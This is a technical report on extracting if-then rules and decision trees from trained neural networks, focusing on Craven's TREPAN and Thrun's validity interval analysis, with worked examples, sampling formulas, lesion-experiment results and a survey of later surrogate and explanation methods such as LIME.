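# TREPAN and validity interval analysis: extracting rules from neural networks by queries and by intervals

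## Background: what it means to extract a rule from a network

Rule extraction is the task of describing, in if-then rules or a decision tree, how a trained neural network classifies its inputs. Researchers worked on it from the late 1980s through the 1990s, when networks had begun to outperform the common rule-learning programs on some problems but gave users almost no way to see why a case was classified as it was. This report covers two methods from the mid-1990s. TREPAN, by Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, queries the network with many chosen inputs and fits a decision tree to the classes it returns. Validity interval analysis, by Sebastian Thrun, then at the University of Bonn, takes a proposed rule and tries to prove from the network's weights that the rule holds for every input it covers.

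### Why a trained network is hard to read

A feed-forward network consists of layers of simple units, each of which holds a number, its activation. The activations of the input layer represent the case at hand: a patient's temperature, say, or a 1 or 0 for the presence or absence of a symptom. Every later unit multiplies the activations that reach it by the weights on the connections, adds up the products, and adds a constant of its own, the bias. The result is the unit's net input:

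net = w1·a1 + w2·a2 + … + bias

The unit then passes this sum through a squashing function. A common choice is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−net)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A decision procedure then turns the output activations into a predicted class. With a single output unit, the network usually predicts the class when the activation exceeds 0.5, which for the logistic function means that the net input is positive. With one output unit per class, it predicts the class whose unit has the highest activation. The units between input and output are called hidden units. Training adjusts all the weights and biases until the outputs fit a set of labelled examples.

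All of these numbers can be inspected, but the network is still hard to understand. Craven (1996) gives three reasons in his doctoral thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*. First, a typical network of the time had hundreds or thousands of weights. Second, the hidden units combine inputs, so the effect of one input depends on the values of the others, and raising it can push one case towards a class and another case away from it. Third, hidden units tend to learn distributed representations. A feature that a doctor would have a name for may exist in the network only as a pattern of activation across many hidden units, each of which is also part of many other patterns. Someone who works out exactly what one hidden unit computes may therefore learn very little about the network.

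Several groups tried to train networks so that each hidden unit stands for something a person recognises. In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (1995), Thrun objected that this approach would rule out most existing networks, and that distributed representations are often credited with helping networks generalise well to new cases.

The complaint was common. Baron (1994), in *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks*, called networks "black boxes" whose decisions nobody can explain. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, compared a trained network to Fermat's remark about his last theorem, in which he announced a wonderful discovery but left out its content. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, warned that without some means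 of explanation, networks might never reach their full potential.

Craven gives more specific uses for a readable model. Users in a field like medical diagnosis want to check how a system reaches its decisions before they trust it. Scientists may use the model to find relationships in the data that nobody had noticed. It can explain an individual decision, even when nobody needs to understand the whole model. It can also help users choose better input features for the next round of training. If training began from a rough set of expert rules, the model shows how training changed them.

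Rule extraction is for problems on which neural networks have predicted new cases better than tree and rule learners. Such problems exist because learning methods differ in which patterns they pick up easily. Often, though, it is better to skip the network and train a decision tree directly on the data.

### A network small enough to take apart

Craven's thesis contains an example that fits on one line. Its network has five yes/no inputs, x1 to x5, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and one output unit. There is no hidden layer, which makes it a perceptron. The weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and the bias is −9. In place of a squashing function the output unit has a plain threshold, so the output is 1 exactly when

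6·x1 + 4·x2 + 4·x3 + 0·x4 − 4·x5 − 9 > 0

and 0 otherwise. A conjunctive rule lists conditions that must all hold, such as "if x1 and x2 are true and x5 is false, the output is 1". To test a rule, fix the inputs it mentions and let all the others take the values that hurt the sum most. If the sum is still positive, the rule holds for every input it covers. Three rules pass:

| The output is 1 if | Sum from the fixed inputs and the bias | Least favourable values of the rest | Lowest possible sum |
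|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2 and x3 are true | 6 + 4 + 4 − 9 = 5 | x5 true (−4) | 1 |
| x1 and x2 are true, x5 is false | 6 + 4 − 9 = 1 | x3 false (0) | 1 |
| x1 and x3 are true, x5 is false | 6 + 4 − 9 = 1 | x2 false (0) | 1 |

(Anyone who checks this against the thesis will find a slip there. For the second rule, the text allows x3 and x4 to add up to 6 between them. With weights of 4 and 0 they can add at most 4. The rule holds either way.)

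Each of the three rules is also as general as possible. If we drop the condition on x5 from the second rule, the sum can range from −3 (x3 false, x5 true) to 5 (x3 true, x5 false), so the shorter rule is wrong for some of the inputs it covers. Dropping any other condition from any of the three rules has the same effect.

Do the three rules catch every input with output 1? A little algebra settles it. If x1 is false, the sum is at most 4 + 4 − 9 = −1, so x1 has to be true. With x1 true, the condition becomes 4·x2 + 4·x3 − 4·x5 > 3, or x2 + x3 − x5 > 0.75. The left side is a whole number, so it must be at least 1. Adding 1 to both sides gives

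x2 + x3 + (1 − x5) ≥ 2

and the three terms on the left count how many of the conditions "x2 true", "x3 true" and "x5 false" hold. So the network outputs 1 exactly when x1 is true and at least two of those three conditions hold. In the notation of the field, that is "x1 and 2-of-{x2, x3, not x5}".

A condition of this second sort is an M-of-N test, which holds when at least M of the N listed conditions hold. Towell and Shavlik adopted such tests after noticing that the conjunctive rules they extracted from networks often shared one structure, so that four rules could be combined into a single "if 3 of these 4". They also point out that M-of-N tests can still express an ordinary "and" (N-of-N) and an ordinary "or" (1-of-N). The saving grows fast with N, and a 5-of-10 test replaces 252 conjunctive rules.

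For larger networks, a rule also states conditions on the inputs under which the network, together with its decision procedure, predicts a given class. When the inputs are real numbers, the conditions are ranges, such as "x1 lies between 0.3 and 0.5".

### How many rules there are to try

Testing one rule on a perceptron takes a few additions. Finding the right rules to test is harder because there are so many candidates. A conjunctive rule can require each yes/no input to be true, require it to be false, or leave it out, so there are 3^n possible rules for n inputs. That is 243 rules for the five-input example, about 3.5 billion for 20 inputs, and about 7 × 10^23 for 50 inputs.

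Early methods treated extraction as a search through this space. They started from the rule with no conditions and added conditions one at a time until they found the most general valid rules. For a single unit, the signs of the weights narrow the search. If a weight is positive and activations cannot be negative, setting that input to true cannot lower the unit's activation, so a rule for output 1 never needs the condition that the input is false. Each input then appears in one fixed form or not at all, and the count falls to 2^n, which is 32 candidates for the perceptron and about a million for 20 inputs. The count still grows exponentially, and the reduction disappears when there are hidden units between input and output, because an input may then raise the output in some cases and lower it in others.

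The other remedy was to limit the length of the rules, as Saito and Nakano did in 1988 in one of the first extraction methods. With 50 inputs and at most three conditions per rule, only 161,801 candidates remain. But some networks have no valid rules that short. For one of Towell and Shavlik's molecular biology problems, the smallest safe limit could have required examining more than 100,000 combinations. They capped the number of rules instead, and their search program still returned about 300 rules on each of their two biological problems. Three hundred rules describe a network in some sense, but a biologist is unlikely to read that many.

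### What makes a description a good one

Craven defines the task as producing a description of a trained network that people can understand and that closely approximates the network's predictions. He also sets out four requirements for extraction methods, which often recur in comparisons of these methods.

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the extracted description and the network predict the same class. It depends on which inputs are counted, so a fidelity figure means little without the distribution they came from. Suppose we drop the third of the perceptron's rules. The other two disagree with the network on only two of the 32 possible inputs, those with x1 and x3 true and x2 and x5 false, so fidelity over all inputs is 94%. It is 87.5% over the 16 inputs with x2 false, and zero for a user whose cases are all ones that only the dropped rule covered.

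Accuracy is the share of inputs that the description classifies correctly according to their real labels, normally measured on cases not used in training. It can differ from fidelity, which is the share of inputs on which the description agrees with the network. If a two-class network is right 90% of the time and a tree matches it on 95% of the same cases, the tree's accuracy can be anything from 85% to 95%, depending on whether the disagreements fall on cases the network got right or on its mistakes. For someone auditing the network, a tree that corrects the network's errors is a worse description of it than a tree that reproduces them.

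Comprehensibility is how easily a person, in Craven's case an expert in the subject matter, can inspect and understand the description. It is by far the hardest of these criteria to measure, and it conflicts with fidelity because a difficult problem may have no rule set that is both short and faithful. Craven criticizes earlier methods for giving the user no controlled way to trade one for the other.

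Scalability describes how a method's running time and the number of rules it extracts grow with the network's inputs, units and weights. A method that writes rules for every hidden unit scales badly in the number of rules, since a bigger network yields more rules even when what it has learned is no more complicated.

A rule-extraction method is general if it places no special requirements on a network's architecture, training or inputs. Many methods of the time were not general, because they needed a special training procedure, a special architecture, or inputs with only a few discrete values.

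Craven noticed that the most general methods tended to scale worst. He calls Thrun's method perhaps the most general of those he reviewed, because it requires only that the squashing functions be continuous and monotonic (never falling as the net input rises), but he criticises it for lacking an efficient search. With TREPAN, he tried to develop a method that was both general and scalable.

### Rules for the whole network, or for each unit

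One of two broad ways to extract rules from a network with hidden units is to write rules for each unit in terms of the units that feed it, then combine them. Craven illustrates this with a network of three hidden units. The first is on when x1 and x2 are true, the second when x2, x3 and x4 are true, and the third when x5 is true. The output is on when any hidden unit is on. Substituting the hidden units' rules into the output's rule shows that the output is on when x1 and x2 are true, when x2, x3 and x4 are true, or when x5 is true. The search takes less computation this way because each unit is a small perceptron, so the shortcut based on the signs of the weights applies.

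This approach assumes that every hidden unit is approximately either on or off. Towell and Shavlik state this assumption openly, and it was reasonable for them because they built their networks from existing expert rules, so each hidden unit stood for a named concept before training started. In an ordinary network, the assumption can fail badly. For example, suppose an output unit has a weight of 2 from each of two hidden units and a bias of −1.5. If the hidden units are treated as on or off, the output unit follows the rule "on if either hidden unit is on". When both hidden units have activation 0.4, both round to off, so the rule predicts that the output is off. But the actual net input is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1.5 = 0.1, which is positive, so the network predicts the class.

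The other way is to relate the outputs directly to the inputs and leave the hidden units out of the description. Andrews and colleagues supplied the labels that most later writers use. Unit-by-unit extraction is "decompositional", the direct kind is "pedagogical" because it treats the network as a teacher, and methods that mix the two are "eclectic". *The truth will come to light* (Tickle, Andrews and colleagues, 1998) calls this scheme the ADT taxonomy, after the initials of the three who proposed it. Craven makes much the same division, but calls rules from inputs to outputs "global" and rules about single units "local". He does not use "local" in its present-day sense, for an explanation of one particular prediction.

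TREPAN and validity interval analysis are both pedagogical methods, since their results relate a network's inputs to its outputs. Thrun stresses that validity interval analysis treats the network "as a whole". Zilke's *Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks* lists it among the pedagogical approaches, and Duch's *Neural methods of knowledge extraction* calls it a global method. A pedagogical method need not be a black-box one, which sees only what goes into the network and what comes out, though people often treat the two terms as equivalent. TREPAN is black-box. It needs only the class the network returns for a given input, so Craven could also offer it for classifiers that are not neural networks. Validity interval analysis needs every weight and bias, because it works by passing ranges of activation through the layers.

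The labels are imprecise in other cases too. Towell and Shavlik's algorithm forms one rule for each hidden and output unit, which seems to match the definition of decompositional, but Zilke classifies it as eclectic, perhaps because one of its steps runs the training examples through the network.

### Two kinds of question

Learning theory provides a sharper way to distinguish TREPAN from validity interval analysis, based on two of the query types in Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988). Angluin studied a learner who has to identify an unknown set by putting questions to an oracle, a source that always answers correctly. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a chosen element belongs to the unknown set. In a subset query, the learner asks whether every element of a chosen set belongs to the unknown set. If not, the oracle returns a counterexample, an element of the chosen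 set that lies outside the unknown one. Angluin also considers a restricted subset query, which the oracle answers only yes or no.

In rule extraction, the unknown set is all the inputs to which the network gives class C. A membership query means running the network once. A subset query means asking whether the network gives class C to every input in some region, which is the same as asking whether the rule "if the input lies in this region, the class is C" is true. In the perceptron, the rule "if x1 and x2 are true, the output is 1" covers eight inputs. The answer to its subset query is no, because any input with x1, x2 and x5 true and x3 false is a counterexample.

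If a region contains only eight inputs, eight membership queries are enough to check whether the network classifies them all the same way. But a region of real-valued inputs usually contains infinitely many points, so no finite number of queries can establish this. TREPAN makes only membership queries. Thrun's method tries to answer the subset query by calculating from the weights, but unlike Angluin's ideal oracle, it sometimes fails to confirm a true rule.

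Subset queries can be far more powerful than membership queries. A network with a single unit can take 20 yes/no inputs and output 1 for exactly one of the 1,048,576 possible combinations and 0 for the rest. Finding that combination by membership queries alone can take 1,048,575 of them, by an argument of Angluin's, because in the worst case every combination tried gives 0 until only one is left. With subset queries about regions, 20 are enough. The first is whether the network outputs 0 for every combination in which x1 is true. If yes, x1 is false in the special combination, and if no, x1 is true. The other 19 queries settle x2 through x20 in the same way.

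A membership query to a network, however, takes almost no effort. Angluin pointed out that when the oracle is a human expert, the hard part can be making up the case. To ask about a possible tumour, for example, a program would first have to generate a simulated X-ray with the right features. A network will classify any list of numbers of the right length, any number of times. *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1994) used this to propose treating extraction as a learning problem, with the network supplying the labels, instead of a search through candidate rules. The example with the single special input is also less of a problem if the goal is fidelity. A tree that always predicts 0 would disagree with that network on one input in a million, and few users would care if that input never occurs in practice. The success of a method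 that learns from membership queries therefore depends heavily on which inputs it submits.

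## How TREPAN chooses the inputs it asks about

TREPAN builds a decision tree. A case starts at the top node, or root, where a test such as "is cholesterol above 200?" sends it down one of two branches. Further tests follow until the case reaches a leaf, which holds a predicted class. C4.5 and CART, the most widely used tree learners of the time, build such trees from labelled examples. At each node they pick the test that best separates the classes, split the examples by it, and repeat this on each part. TREPAN does much the same, but it can also make up new cases and get their classes from the network.

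### Three uses of the oracle

In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996), Craven and Shavlik use the network as an oracle for three purposes. First, TREPAN relabels the training data by replacing each example's true label with the network's prediction. A patient with heart disease whom the network classifies as healthy is therefore labeled healthy, since the tree is meant to describe the network.

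The second purpose is to choose the test at each node. Ordinary tree learners run short of data deeper in the tree because every split divides the examples further. One of the data sets in Craven's thesis describes 303 heart patients. If every test split them evenly, a node four tests below the root would receive about 19 patients, and with so few, a useless test can look good by luck. TREPAN sets a minimum sample for each node. If fewer training examples reach the node, it makes up the difference with new inputs labelled by the network. The minimum was 1,000 in the 1996 paper and 10,000 in the thesis. With the thesis minimum, the node with 19 patients would get 9,981 artificial ones.

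The third purpose is to decide whether a node should be a leaf. An ordinary learner stops splitting when all the examples at a node have the same class, even if there are only 19 of them. TREPAN keeps querying the network about further inputs that would reach the node, and makes it a leaf only if a large enough sample all gets one class. (The next section gives the stopping rule.)

The 1996 paper and Craven's thesis use the word "oracle" slightly differently. In the paper, a query can be a partial description, such as "x1 is true", and the oracle fills in the other values before the network classifies the result. In the thesis, a separate routine fills in the missing values, and the oracle only labels complete inputs. The computation is the same, but the thesis makes it clearer that the network has no part in choosing the inputs.

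### Where the artificial inputs come from

An input is only useful at a node if it would reach that node. Suppose the root tests whether x1 is true, and its "true" branch leads to a node that tests 1-of-{x2, x3}. An input that reaches the "true" branch of that second node must have x1 true and at least one of x2 and x3 true. The tests don't fix the other values, so TREPAN needs a way to choose them.

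Craven wanted TREPAN's tree to be most faithful where real cases are likely to fall. He considered uniform sampling, which makes every input that satisfies the conditions equally likely, reasonable if the goal is a tree equally faithful everywhere. But he expected that for many networks no tree small enough to read could achieve that.

The most direct way to do this is to use real cases that have no labels. In molecular biology, for example, there was far more DNA sequence than anyone had characterised, and a robot can record any number of sensor readings. Such data is of little use for ordinary supervised training, but it suits TREPAN because the network supplies the labels. Where no such supply exists, TREPAN uses its default method, which is to estimate how input values are distributed and draw inputs from that estimate, called an instance model.

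The default model treats each feature separately. For a feature with a few discrete values, it records how often each value occurs in the training set. If 30% of patients have a certain type of chest pain, an artificial patient has it with probability 0.3. For a continuous feature it uses a kernel density estimate, which places a narrow bell curve on each training value and averages the curves:

f(x) = (1/m) · Σ_j [1 / (σ·√(2π))] · exp(−(x − μ_j)² / (2σ²)), with σ = 1/√m

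Here m is the number of training examples, μ_j is the feature's value in the j-th example, and σ is the width of each bell. (The thesis prints a slightly different exponent, which would keep the density from integrating to 1.) The width is 0.1 with 100 examples and 0.01 with 10,000. The estimate is smooth when data is scarce and converges to the true density as the data grows. The width does not depend on a feature's units, so the formula suits features rescaled to similar ranges, as network inputs usually are. To draw a value, the standard procedure picks a training value at random and adds normally distributed noise of width σ.

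The weakness of this model is that it draws every feature independently. The probability of a whole input is the product of the probabilities of its values:

P(x) = f1(x1) · f2(x2) · … · fn(xn)

Suppose a data set has 50 men and 50 women, and 10 of the women are pregnant. The model draws sex and pregnancy independently, with a 50% chance of male and a 10% chance of pregnant, so about 5% of the patients it generates are pregnant men.

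### Local models

TREPAN partly corrects for this by re-estimating the distributions as the tree grows. If the root splits the patients by sex, the training examples at the "male" node include no pregnancies, so a model estimated from those examples alone would never generate a pregnant patient. Craven calls this a local model. It captures some of the dependence between features, because each feature's distribution depends on the tests above the node. But it is estimated from fewer examples, and an estimate from 15 cases may be worse than one from 300 that ignores the split.

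TREPAN gives a node its own model if any feature's distribution in the node's training examples differs significantly from its distribution at the nearest ancestor that has its own model. It runs a statistical test on each feature, leaving out those that the splits above the node already constrain. If no feature differs significantly, the node uses the ancestor's model.

For discrete features the comparison is a chi-squared test. If the node has mA examples, a_i of them with value i, and the ancestor has mB examples, b_i of them with value i, the statistic is

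χ² = Σ_i (√(mB/mA)·a_i − √(mA/mB)·b_i)² / (a_i + b_i)

It is zero when the proportions are the same and grows as they diverge. For continuous features TREPAN uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares cumulative distributions. For each value x, take the fraction of examples below x at the node and at the ancestor. The largest gap between the two fractions, over all x, is the statistic D. The chance of a gap at least this large when both samples come from the same distribution is approximately

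2 · Σ_j (−1)^(j−1) · exp(−2j²λ²), with λ = (√me + 0.12 + 0.11/√me) · D and me = mA·mB/(mA + mB)

where j runs over 1, 2, 3 and so on.

Because each feature tested adds another chance of a false alarm, TREPAN applies the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Craven set the overall level at 0.10, so with ten features to compare, each test uses a level of 0.01.

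On small data sets, the correction can make TREPAN miss real differences. Suppose the 100 patients have ten features besides sex, and only pregnancy differs between the men and the whole group. The node has 50 men, none pregnant, and the root has 100 patients, 10 of them pregnant. The chi-squared statistic is 5.0 + 0.36 = 5.36. With the two degrees of freedom that the thesis assigns to a two-valued feature, the threshold at the 0.01 level is 9.21, so the difference is not significant. The node therefore keeps the root's model, which makes about one in ten of its artificial men pregnant. With a minimum sample of 10,000, TREPAN would generate about 995 pregnant men in addition to the 50 real men. Without the correction, the threshold would have been 4.61, and the node would have had its own model. It would also have had its own model with ten times as many patients in the same proportions,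 because the statistic would then be 53.6.

### Drawing a single input

The routine that produces one input is called DrawInstance. It has to respect every test on the path from the root to the node, and an M-of-N test can be satisfied in several ways. It works in three steps:

1. For each feature, collect the conditions that must hold outright, and restrict the feature's distribution to the values they allow.
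2. For each M-of-N test, choose one of its conditions at random, with probability proportional to how likely that condition is under the current distributions. Make it a fixed requirement, update the distribution of its feature, and repeat until M of the conditions hold.
3. Draw a value for each feature from its restricted distribution.

If the path takes the "false" branch of an M-of-N test, step 2 instead makes N − M + 1 of the conditions fail, so fewer than M can hold.

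Craven illustrates the routine with a feature x1, which is uniform between 0 and 1, and a feature x2, which is true or false with equal probability. The root tests whether x1 is above 0.4, the next node tests 1-of-{x1 below 0.6, x2 true}, and the input has to pass both tests. After step 1, x1 is uniform between 0.4 and 1. The condition "x1 below 0.6" then has probability 0.2/0.6 = 1/3, and "x2 true" has probability 1/2. These add up to 5/6, so step 2 selects the condition on x1 with probability (1/3)/(5/6) = 2/5 and the condition on x2 with probability 3/5. Suppose it selects "x2 true". One condition is enough for a 1-of-2 test, so the routine moves on to step 3, where it might draw x1 = 0.65 with x2 true.

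Craven describes the result as a draw from the features' joint distribution, given that the constraints hold, but this is only approximately right. In the example, both conditions hold in 2/5 of the inputs the routine produces: 2/5 × 1/2 from the cases where it selects the condition on x1, plus 3/5 × 1/3 from the others. In the exact conditional distribution, both hold with probability (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4. DrawInstance therefore produces too many inputs that satisfy more conditions of an M-of-N test than the test requires. An exact method would draw inputs without regard to the test and discard those that fail it, but this can be very slow. One of the trees in the thesis contains an 11-of-13 test. If each condition held independently half of the time, only one draw in 89 would pass. Craven's experiments vary the instance model but not this step, so it is hard to know how much the distortion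 matters.

To keep this step simple, TREPAN also prevents a feature from appearing in more than one M-of-N test on the same path. Without this restriction, a path could require 1-of-{x1, x2}, 1-of-{not x1, x3} and 1-of-{not x1, not x3}. If the routine satisfied the first test by making x1 true, the second would require x3 to be true and the third would require it to be false. The routine would have to go back and make x1 false and x2 true, which is the only way to satisfy all three. With many overlapping tests this becomes the satisfiability problem, which is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. When no two M-of-N tests share a feature, a choice made for one cannot block another. A test on a single feature may still reuse a feature from an M-of-N test, as with x1 in Craven's example. Craven adds that the restriction makes trees easier to read, since nobody has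 to work out how overlapping tests interact. The drawback is that M-of-N tests below a long one near the root cannot use any of its features.

### What happened when Craven removed the queries

Craven tested these methods with lesion experiments, removing or replacing one part of TREPAN and comparing the results with the full version. He used six classification problems, grew trees of up to 31 internal nodes, and measured fidelity on test cases after each new node.

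The fidelity curves for local models and for a single global model were nearly indistinguishable on all six problems. Craven kept the local models because they took little computation and never made the results worse.

He then tested two versions with larger changes. One drew its queries uniformly, without an instance model, and the other queried the network only to relabel the training examples.

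| Problem | Examples | Fidelity with uniform queries | Fidelity with no new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-coding DNA | 20,000 | Little affected | Little affected |
| Heart disease | 303 | Considerably worse | Worse |
| NETtalk (stress in English words) | 5,438 | Considerably worse | Worse |
| Promoters (DNA sites where gene transcription starts) | 468 | Little affected | Worse |
| Telephone line faults | 2,686 | Much worse | Considerably better |
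| Congressional voting | 435 | Little affected | Little affected |

The results for heart disease and promoters show the effect of having too little data. Without queries, small trees separated the training examples completely, which left no data to guide further splits, and fidelity often fell as the trees grew. On the protein-coding problem, each training set had about 15,000 examples, more than the minimum sample, so even the full version of TREPAN made no queries to choose its first test.

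The telephone result is the important one, because there the queries did harm. With them, TREPAN's trees agreed with the trained model on 89.3% of test cases. Without them, agreement rose to over 95%. (The trained model in this case was a group of 20 networks whose predictions were combined.)

### Why the queries did harm

Craven attributes the telephone result to the many known dependencies among that problem's features, which a model that draws each feature separately cannot represent. For example, suppose five yes/no features always agree in real cases and are all true half of the time. If each is drawn independently with an even chance of being true, the five agree in only 2 of 32 equally likely combinations, so about 94% of the artificial inputs could never occur in real cases.

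Such inputs also make up most of the sample. Holding out a tenth of the 2,686 telephone cases for testing leaves about 2,400 for training, so roughly three-quarters of the 10,000 inputs at the root are artificial. At a node that 100 real cases reach, 99% are artificial. The tree therefore uses its limited number of nodes to imitate the network on impossible inputs.

Craven did not test this explanation directly, but the three telephone results fit it well. Fidelity was lowest with uniform queries, higher with the instance model, and highest with real cases only, so it rose as the inputs became more realistic. Local models did not improve fidelity, and Craven left open whether they were no better at estimating the data or whether better estimates don't help in extracting trees. The telephone results count against the second possibility, because real cases clearly gave higher fidelity than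 the model. More likely, the local models were not much better than the global one, since they help only once the tree has split on the right feature, and the significance test rejects many of them when data is scarce.

Drawing more queries would not have corrected for a wrong query distribution. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017), cited more fully below, defines an ideal tree as the one its algorithm would grow from infinitely many queries. A larger sample brings the real tree closer to this ideal, but the ideal depends on the distribution the queries come from. Craven also reviews theoretical results showing that certain kinds of tree can be learned to any desired accuracy from enough examples, and notes that these results hold only if the examples come from the true distribution, which an estimated model does not provide.

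### More realistic queries

Craven proposed building knowledge of the problem into the instance model. For the telephone data he suggested a Bayesian network, a model that records which features depend on which others and how strongly. TREPAN would then need an inference algorithm to draw inputs that follow the Bayesian network's distribution and satisfy the tests on a path. He left this for future work.

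*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) also grows a tree greedily from queries at each node, as TREPAN does, but draws the inputs from a mixture of Gaussians fitted to the training data. The features are independent within each component, but the components have different centres, so the mixture can represent dependence. In the example of five features that always agree, one component would cover the all-true cases and another the all-false ones, and few drawn inputs would mix the two. The trees use only single-feature tests, as the companion paper *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017) explains, so the tests on a path confine each feature to a range. To draw an input, the procedure picks a component according to its weight and its chance of producing an input within all the ranges, then draws each feature from a normal distribution cut off at the ends of its range.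 Unlike DrawInstance, this procedure samples exactly from the fitted mixture, but the trees cannot use M-of-N tests.

A method from late 2025 resembles TREPAN's local models more closely. *Secure and Explainable Fraud Detection in Finance via Hierarchical Multi-source Dataset Distillation* (2025) trains a random forest, a collection of many decision trees. For each leaf, it records the smallest and largest value of every feature among the training cases that end up there, then draws new cases uniformly within those limits, one feature at a time. The features are still independent within a leaf, but a leaf usually covers a small region, so impossible combinations are less likely. Unlike TREPAN's queries, the new cases serve as a synthetic data set for fraud detection.

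Most recent work on this problem concerns surrogates, simple models trained to imitate a complicated one, especially those that explain a single prediction. The best-known method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations). It makes many altered copies of one input, gets the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. According to the survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), LIME makes these copies by switching parts of the input on or off independently, so it makes the same independence assumption as TREPAN's instance model. *ABLE* (2025) notes that the quality of the linear model depends heavily on the sampled points, and *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) lists instability as a weakness of LIME because small changes in the sampling can change the explanation significantly.

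For text and images, researchers have started to use generative models to produce the altered copies. LIME normally alters a text by deleting words, which can turn "The movie was bad" into "movie bad", a string unlike ordinary text. *LIME-LLM* (2026) has a language model write fluent variants that change one feature at a time. For images, *Inpainting Insights* (2026) uses an inpainting model, which fills in missing parts of a picture plausibly. Its altered images were closer to the original data than LIME's, by a standard statistical distance between sets of images, and its explanations scored better on a saliency metric. The method takes more computation than LIME, and the paper calls for further metrics and models to confirm the gain in explanation quality.

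Realism is only one reason to change the sampling. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) lists nine variants of LIME that change it, with different aims. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes DLIME, which replaces random changes with clustering, and US-LIME, which prefers inputs close to the point where the model's prediction changes. Inputs near that boundary provide more information about the model per query, but they may not resemble real cases. A tree fitted to them could be accurate about parts of the boundary where no real case falls.

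For some models, no distribution has to be chosen. Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 that any random forest can be converted into a single decision tree of minimal size that gives the same prediction for every input, as the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports. Finding this tree is NP-hard, so it can take very long for large forests. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) reaches perfect fidelity to tree-based models through queries that return counterfactuals, which are inputs similar to the one submitted but classified differently. On two standard data sets, it needed fewer queries than earlier attacks. Both methods work because a tree-based model divides the inputs into boxes. A neural network's boundaries between classes can be slanted or curved, and Craven points out that with real-valued features, a complete tree for such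 a network may be impossible. Fitting a tree to a network therefore still requires deciding which inputs matter.

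## How TREPAN grows its tree

Once TREPAN has a sample of inputs at a node and the class the network assigns to each, it has to choose a test for the node, select the next node to expand, and determine when to stop.

### The queue of nodes

TREPAN starts with a single leaf, which predicts the class the network gives most often, and puts it in a queue. It then repeatedly takes the node at the head of the queue, chooses a test for it, and creates a child for each outcome. Each child receives the training examples that pass down its branch, plus enough artificial inputs to reach the minimum sample size, and predicts the most common class among them. Unless the child already qualifies as a finished leaf, it joins the queue. TREPAN stores the test outcomes an input needs to reach the child with it, so that the sampling routine can generate inputs that satisfy them.

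The tree assigns a class to every possible input at every stage of its growth, even when it is a single leaf. Craven considers this an advantage over methods such as Thrun's, which collect rules one at a time, because inputs that no rule covers become harder to find as the rules accumulate.

C4.5 finishes one branch before it starts the next. The order makes no difference there, because the examples are fixed and the decision to stop at a node depends only on that node. TREPAN also stops when the whole tree reaches a size limit, so the order determines which parts of the tree get built. It always expands the node with the highest value of

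f(N) = reach(N) · (1 − fidelity(N))

Here reach(N) is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at node N, and fidelity(N) is the share of those on which the prediction at N matches the network's. TREPAN estimates reach by multiplying the shares of the sample that go down each branch on the path from the root to N. If the root sends 40% of its sample down one branch, and the next test sends half of those on to N, reach(N) is 0.2.

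The product f(N) is the share of all inputs that reach N and get a different class there from the network's. A node that 40% of inputs reach, with 95% fidelity, scores 0.02, as does a node that 5% of inputs reach, with 60% fidelity. The sum of f over all the leaves is the tree's total disagreement with the network, so f(N) is the most that splitting N further could add to the tree's fidelity. The next split may add much less, or nothing.

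To test the effect of this best-first rule, Craven compared TREPAN with a version that adds a whole level of the tree at a time, giving trees of 1, 3, 7, 15 or 31 internal nodes. The two versions had similar fidelity curves on all six of his classification problems, so best-first growth did not make the trees noticeably more faithful. It does let a user choose sizes in between, such as a tree of exactly five internal nodes.

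### Choosing a single-feature test

TREPAN begins with the best test on one feature. For a yes/no feature, the test separates true from false. For a discrete feature with more values, each candidate test separates one value from the rest, as in "is the colour red?". For a numeric feature, the candidates are thresholds halfway between neighbouring values in the data whose examples have different classes. Fayyad and Irani proved in 1992 that the threshold with the highest information gain always lies between examples of different classes, so TREPAN can skip the other thresholds without missing the best one.

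In Craven's text, these neighbouring values come from the training examples at the node, although his pseudocode would include the artificial inputs too. If only training examples count, a node with 19 of them has at most 18 thresholds per feature. Ten thousand artificial inputs would then help TREPAN judge those thresholds but would not add any.

Information gain measures how much a test reduces the mixture of classes. For a set S in which class c makes up a share p_c, the mixture in bits is

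info(S) = −Σ_c p_c · log2(p_c)

Info(S) is 0 when all inputs in S have the same class and 1 when two classes are equally common. The gain of a test is info(S) minus the average info of the branches, weighted by how many inputs go down each.

### Widening it to an M-of-N test

The best single-feature test is only the starting point, or seed. TREPAN tries to improve it by adding conditions until it has an M-of-N test, an idea that comes from a tree learner called ID2-of-3. Murphy and Pazzani (1991), in *Constructive Induction of M-of-N Terms*, built such tests greedily and used them as the internal nodes of decision trees. The teaching summary UC Irvine's *ID-2-of-3 (Murphy & Pazzani, 1991)* gives the example "at least two of: age under 15, normal tears, astigmatic". ID2-of-3 starts from the single condition with the highest information gain and has two ways to change a test:

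- Add a condition and leave M alone, which makes the test easier to satisfy. For example, 2-of-{x1, x2} becomes 2-of-{x1, x2, x3}.
- Add a condition and raise M by one, which makes the test harder to satisfy. For example, 2-of-{x1, x2} becomes 3-of-{x1, x2, x3}.

TREPAN uses the same two operators. Neither removes a condition, but a test can still shrink. For example, if the search adds "x3 false" to 2-of-{x1, x2, x3}, exactly one of the two conditions on x3 holds for any input. TREPAN then automatically removes both and lowers M by one, which leaves 1-of-{x1, x2}. It also does not put two conditions in a test when one implies the other, such as "x3 above 0.5" and "x3 above 0.8".

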